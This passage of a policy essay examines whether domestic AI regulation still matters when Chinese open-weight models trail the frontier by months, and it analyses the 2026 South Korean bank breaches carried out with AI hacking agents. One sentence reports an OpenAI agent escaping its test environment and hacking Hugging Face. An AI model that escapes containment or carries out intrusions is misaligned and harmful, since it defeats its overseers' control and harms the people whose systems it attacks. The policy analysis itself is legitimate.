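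OpenAI was more explicit in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI policy. The company cited DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was small and shrinking. It argued that a growing number of state laws would hold back American developers and help Chinese ones. It asked the federal government to override those laws for companies that voluntarily cooperated with federal authorities. Less than two years earlier, Altman had asked the Senate to license the most powerful systems.

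According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, a 2025 Senate draft would have barred states from passing AI laws for ten years, to avoid a patchwork of local rules. Amodei objected that ten years was far too long given the pace of the technology, and that the ban might leave regulators with no active oversight. The Senate removed the provision in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

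A federal law that required American developers to test their models would leave DeepSeek as free as a Californian one does. Competition with China, which supporters of the moratorium often mentioned, is therefore no reason to prefer federal duties to state ones.

### Where the premises hold

Whether a foreign model is "about as capable" depends on the ability and the date. Free Chinese models can very probably do anything the leading models could do a year ago, but they usually lack the leading models' newest abilities because the best followers are still months behind. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States should judge Chinese systems by what they can do and not only by how far behind they are. That supports the objection, since an attacker who only needs a working exploit can use any model that produces one, even if an American model would have written a better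 one.

In practice, AI laws come close to binding only domestic developers. American state laws do not exempt foreign companies, but their compute thresholds exclude companies that train their models with less compute, and the EU would struggle to enforce an order in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based.

The premise about switching is the weakest. A criminal planning an attack has a strong reason to switch, but some of the harm that frontier rules address involves no user at all. The existence of free Chinese models made no difference when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

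The cost of compliance depends on the type of duty. Good public figures are scarce, but suppose, for illustration, that a law requires 20 extra employees at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. The heavier duties in the state laws begin at $500 million of revenue, so the smallest company they cover would spend 2% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $20 billion of revenue would spend 0.05%. Paperwork costs of that size would not decide the competition with China.

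*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in late 2026 Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Anthropic did so voluntarily, but a law that imposed such delays would cost a company far more than 20 salaries.

The objection would also count against most national safety rules for products that people can buy abroad. Governments usually respond by inspecting imports at the border, which they cannot do with a file that anyone can copy.

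### How many months a rule can gain

Suppose an American rule keeps a model with a dangerous ability off the market for R months. A foreign developer publishes an equally capable model L months after the American model would have come out. Without the rule, the ability reaches the public in month 0. With the rule, it arrives when the rule ends or when the foreign model appears, whichever is sooner:

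time gained = min(R, L)

Recent estimates suggest that the lag, L, is three months for the best open-weight model in December 2026, five months for GLM-5.3 at building exploits, and seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a figure Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to the House committee on China. A year-long rule would therefore gain three, five or seven months, and a permanent ban would gain no more. A two-month rule would gain two months under all three estimates.

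Even these figures overstate the rule's benefit. The American company would probably have offered its model through a service with safeguards, whereas the foreign company publishes weights. If the two developers work independently, the weights appear in month L with or without the rule, so the rule prevents only the misuse that would have got past the American service's safeguards before then.

The result changes if the foreign developer needs to distil the American model, because distillation cannot start until that model is on sale. The rule then delays both models by the full R months. The downloadable version, which nobody can withdraw, arrives in month R + L instead of month L.

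In an intermediate case, distillation only speeds up the follower. The table assumes that the rule lasts 12 months and that, in the intermediate case, the follower would take 50% longer without the American model's outputs.

| Normal lag | Gain if the follower works independently | Gain if distillation only speeds it up | Gain if it cannot start without distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 12 months |
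| 5 months | 5 months | 7.5 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 10.5 months | 12 months |

Which column applies depends on whether Chinese developers rely on distillation attacks, which is disputed. If they do, they belong in the second or third column. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* presents R1 as the case that made such attacks well known, but R1-Zero's training fits the first column better.

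Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai had no ordinary way to distil it, yet within months Z.ai's GLM-5.3 roughly matched its ability to build exploits. This counts against complete dependence on distillation, but the evidence is partial because Z.ai could have learned from Fable, another strong model that Anthropic was selling by July 2026.

Governments can also try to lengthen the lag. Anthropic describes two possible situations in 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead because they tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation, and another in which China is competitive near the frontier because they did not. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both policies, but the arithmetic supports its case. If ending distillation lengthened a five-month lag to seven and a half months, every American rule that held back a dangerous model could be effective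 for another two and a half months.

### What domestic duties do besides delaying a release

New dangers usually appear first in the leading models, and the leading developers are mostly American. A law that requires them to test for dangerous abilities and report the results therefore gives governments a forecast. If an American model can build exploits in April, a bank regulator can expect a downloadable model to do the same by the autumn. The forecast is useful even if the government has no power over the company that publishes the downloadable model.

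Security duties protect the lag. A follower that stole an American model's weights would have all of that model's abilities at once, and L in the example would fall almost to zero. Anyone who opposes domestic regulation because of Chinese competition therefore has a good reason to make an exception for rules that require developers to prevent theft.

Other duties concern models that a company uses internally before release, or never releases. VandeHei and Allen cite Axios reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If those employees are right, some of the most serious hazards in late 2026 were inside two American companies, and foreign developers did not yet have comparable models.

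A country with a large market can also bind foreign companies that want to sell there, but a developer that gives its weights away has little revenue to lose in any one country. This may change as Chinese developers begin to charge large commercial users, because licence fees give them customers and contracts that a foreign court can reach.

### What published weights change

Downloaded copies of a model lack the hosted service's safeguards, and nobody can recall those copies. If users find a trick that makes a hosted model write attack code, the developer can add a filter the same day. Once the weights are published, the developer can only offer a safer version, which nobody has to install.

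A regulator can oversee a hosted model continuously, but if a developer plans to publish a model's weights, it has to take nearly all useful precautions before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data or decide not to publish. Training the model to refuse harmful requests helps less, because users can cheaply undo that training.

After a hearing in June 2025, a member of Congress asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, how Congress could "require or incentivize safety evaluations" of foreign models before they spread on American platforms. The member contrasted R1 with Claude, which had refused requests that R1 fulfilled. Clark (2025) replied that Anthropic researchers had tested R1 for abilities relevant to national security.

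An old copy of a model doesn't improve by itself, and it may become less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws it can find. But people can build better software around it. An attacker used such software in South Korea in the autumn of 2026.

### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and took the personal data of at least 68,000 people. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) calls it the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Most of the victims were customers of Yegaram Savings Bank (about 40,000) or Shinhan Bank (about 25,000). KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 victims and Hana Bank reported 89 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers,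 incomes and loan limits.

In *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike reports that the attacker used ARTEX, a new open-source tool from China in which an AI model searches a network for weaknesses and tries to break in. Security teams use such tools to test their own defences. The attacker's copy of ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, according to Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026).

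But the attacker also used American products. Coker reports that the attacker ran GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a model from the American company xAI, in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. They also asked Claude to help find Telegram groups where they could sell the stolen data.

CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. One file from a Claude Code session contained what looked like the attacker's own details, for a résumé. The details included a birth date that would make the person 19, but gave their age as 26. The police had not established whether the attacker was an individual or a group.

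The case partly supports the objection, because the main tool and the main model were both Chinese, and no duty on American developers would have affected either. It also shows that an attacker with access to Chinese models may still want American ones. Anthropic and xAI could have detected the attacker's use of their models and closed the accounts, and a law could require them to look for such use. Closing the accounts would probably have made the attacker's work less convenient without preventing the break-ins.

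Neither Coker nor Lee reports where V4.1-Flash was running, but the location matters for regulation. The model is too large for an ordinary computer, so a single criminal would more likely have paid for access than run it privately. If the attacker used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have seen the requests and refused them. If an American or South Korean company was hosting the model, that company could have done the same, and its government could have required it to. There would have been no intermediary only if the attacker ran the model on their own hardware.

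It's also unclear whether the attacker needed such a good model. The attacker got into one bank through a service that let brokers check the progress of loan applications, and into another through a system for employees' mobile phones. Lee Eog-weon, the chairman of South Korea's Financial Services Commission, said the official response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". An older model might have been enough against weak defences, in which case a rule about the newest models would not have helped much.

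South Korea also had time to prepare. In June, its financial authorities began discussing whether to relax the rules that separate banks' internal networks from outside services, so that banks could use AI to find their own weaknesses. They were still considering the change in October, after the attacks. A domestic rule that gives regulators five more months to prepare can easily achieve nothing if they spend four of those months discussing one change.

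In their November report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China called South Korea an early warning. The same methods soon appeared elsewhere. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets.

### Who is still within reach

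A government that cannot control DeepSeek can still regulate others, including the organisations that attackers target:

| Actor | What a government can require | Main gap | Role in the South Korean breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Identify customers, watch for attacks, close accounts | Hosts abroad and users with their own hardware | Possibly large, if a host was running V4.1-Flash |
| Deployers | Disclose and test the models in their products | Criminals, who ignore such duties | None known |
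| App stores | Remove an app | Websites and downloaded weights | None known |
| Public buyers | Refuse products built on certain models | Private customers | None known |
| Chip sellers | Obtain licences, check where chips go | Models that developers have already trained | Indirect, through the chips behind the models |
| Banks and other targets | Repair flaws and test defences | Flaws that nobody has found yet | Direct |

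Hosts are the most promising of these for preventing misuse. Running the strongest models takes expensive hardware, so most people who want to use one need a host, and the host can see what they ask for. A host can also restore some of the safeguards that the published weights lack. But this works only until an equally capable model can run on a home computer, which has taken a year or less. If a new ability reaches downloadable models after five months and home computers after twelve, hosts are a useful chokepoint for about seven months. That period would be nine months if downloadable models lagged by three months, and five if they lagged by seven.

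A duty on hosts also reduces privacy, because it requires them to monitor customers. Many companies choose open weights partly to keep their data away from outsiders.

Deployers are easy to find and mostly obey the law, so duties on them can reduce accidents, insecure products and hidden dependence on one supplier, but not deliberate attacks. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, unintentionally made a good case for such duties in July 2026, when he said that a Chinese model is "not a Chinese model anymore" once an American company has downloaded and modified it (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026)). His examples were Cursor and the start-up Thinking Machines, both of which had built on a Moonshot model. He was defending these companies against the charge of using stolen technology, but if the model has become American, an American company can also be responsible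 for its safety.

App stores and public buyers control much less, and nothing they do affects a criminal who uses a model through ARTEX.

Chip controls cannot restrict finished models, but the United States has a large advantage in the chips used to train future ones. Feith (2026) told the Senate banking committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. That gap makes access to Nvidia's chips very valuable, which explains why companies try so hard to get around the controls.

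Congress was considering three bills to tighten the controls. Rocco reports in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that senators planned to add all three to the annual defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to foreign competitors, the Chip Security Act would require ways to detect smuggling, and the MATCH Act would make it harder for China to buy chipmaking equipment from other countries. Lawfare compares the oversight in the AI OVERWATCH Act to that of arms sales, and notes that Sacks, the White House AI czar until March 2026, criticised the bill.

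In South Korea, the banks were the easiest to reach. A parliamentary committee summoned the heads of the five largest banks to a hearing on 19 October and wanted them to commit to spending more on security. Better security protects against attacks using any model, whoever developed it, but only for the organisations that have it, and it does little against other dangers such as biological weapons.

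### Brundage and the prospect of interchangeable models

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, was one of the first to argue that R1 was part of a long pattern. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, he recalls that each time OpenAI improved its models, other companies caught up, typically within months and often at much lower cost. Developers need computing power, data and skilled people, but no secret that the United States could protect forever. He concludes that the United States will not have a monopoly on AI that surpasses human abilities.

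He still wanted strict chip controls, because reasoning models need a lot of computing power both to train and to run. But he thought China was too far along for controls to stop it, so he also wanted the two countries to cooperate on measuring dangerous abilities, keeping advanced systems under human control and setting rules for military AI. He compared R1 to Sputnik, which showed that a fairly advanced country could reach orbit with serious effort, but not that the Soviet Union was ahead in technology generally.

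The record since then supports Brundage's prediction that China would stay close in AI. The combination of chip restrictions and safety cooperation is harder to judge. Chinese officials may doubt that a government trying to restrict their chips wants to cooperate, but the two governments did hold talks in September 2026. Brundage considers domestic obligations worthwhile but insufficient, because he expects other countries to develop the same abilities.

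Some people expect a more complete change, in which the best models become a commodity, like corn or crude oil, and customers choose by price. *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* (Kannegieter, 2025) examines how this would affect regulation. A developer's safety team can prevent misuse only if people use that developer's model. If equally good models are available from companies in several countries, one company's restrictions achieve little, and voluntary agreements fail because there are too many companies to bring together. Kannegieter thinks this would make laws more necessary, but accepts that each new developer makes universal regulation less feasible. He suggests that a shared fear of terrorists might bring the United States and China together.

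Kannegieter wrote in March 2025 that this had not happened yet, and by December 2026 it had happened only for abilities about a year old. His argument therefore applies well to rules about those abilities but less well to rules about the newest models.

### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's criticism

By autumn 2026 Amodei wanted more than transparency. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September, argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. According to VandeHei and Allen, a company would have to wait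 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

Most of these duties concern what happens inside a company, where the objection from foreign models is weakest. An evaluator at Anthropic can find a dangerous experiment whether or not DeepSeek has evaluators. The speed limits are more vulnerable to this objection. Suppose a follower works independently at a steady pace, and each wait delays the leader's next generation by the full length of the wait. A five-month lead would disappear after two generations with three-month waits, or after three generations with two-month waits. In practice the leader would lose less because it would use the time for other work, but a follower that gains even one month per generation eventually catches up.

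Amodei answers that America has other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz (2026), who broadly agrees with him, summarises the argument in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and should protect that lead with the three chip bills. Amodei also wants the United States to seek an understanding with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, much as Brundage proposed. He praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

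The plan therefore depends on measures outside the proposed law. If chip controls and action against distillation lengthen the lag, American developers have time to wait, but they have much less if smuggling continues on the scale reported in 2026. Amodei argued that only a legal requirement could "ensure universal compliance", but an American law would bind only the developers it can reach.

Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, rejected the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were asking for rules to keep out smaller competitors. He wrote that the requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses were building. As the earlier example showed, the same compliance team burdens a small company much more than a large one. However, the existing state laws exempt small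 models, and a federal law could do the same.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports an alternative that Sacks had proposed in September. He told the two companies to slow down voluntarily if they were worried, without asking for an antitrust exemption or a government approval process. He thought product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause, already gave them enough reason to be careful. He added that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". That advice relies on the assumption that frontier AI has few developers, because an agreement between two American companies would achieve little if DeepSeek or Moonshot could soon build the same thing.

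Liability has the same weakness against foreign developers as regulation. A Korean customer whose data was stolen could sue the bank, but would find it much harder to collect damages from DeepSeek for the use of a model it gives away. From 9 December 2026, the EU will apply strict liability to software, so an injured person will not have to prove that the developer was careless. In many cases where the original producer is abroad, the new rules make importers and companies that build the software into their products liable. For Chinese models, liability would therefore fall mostly on deployers in Europe.

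Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. He also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

Sacks's complaint about small developers raises a problem that neither proposal solves. A law that exempts companies with modest computing power and revenue spares American start-ups, but it probably exempts DeepSeek as well. Lowering the thresholds enough to cover DeepSeek would put the full burden on the start-ups, which have to comply, while DeepSeek could still decide whether American customers were worth the effort of complying.
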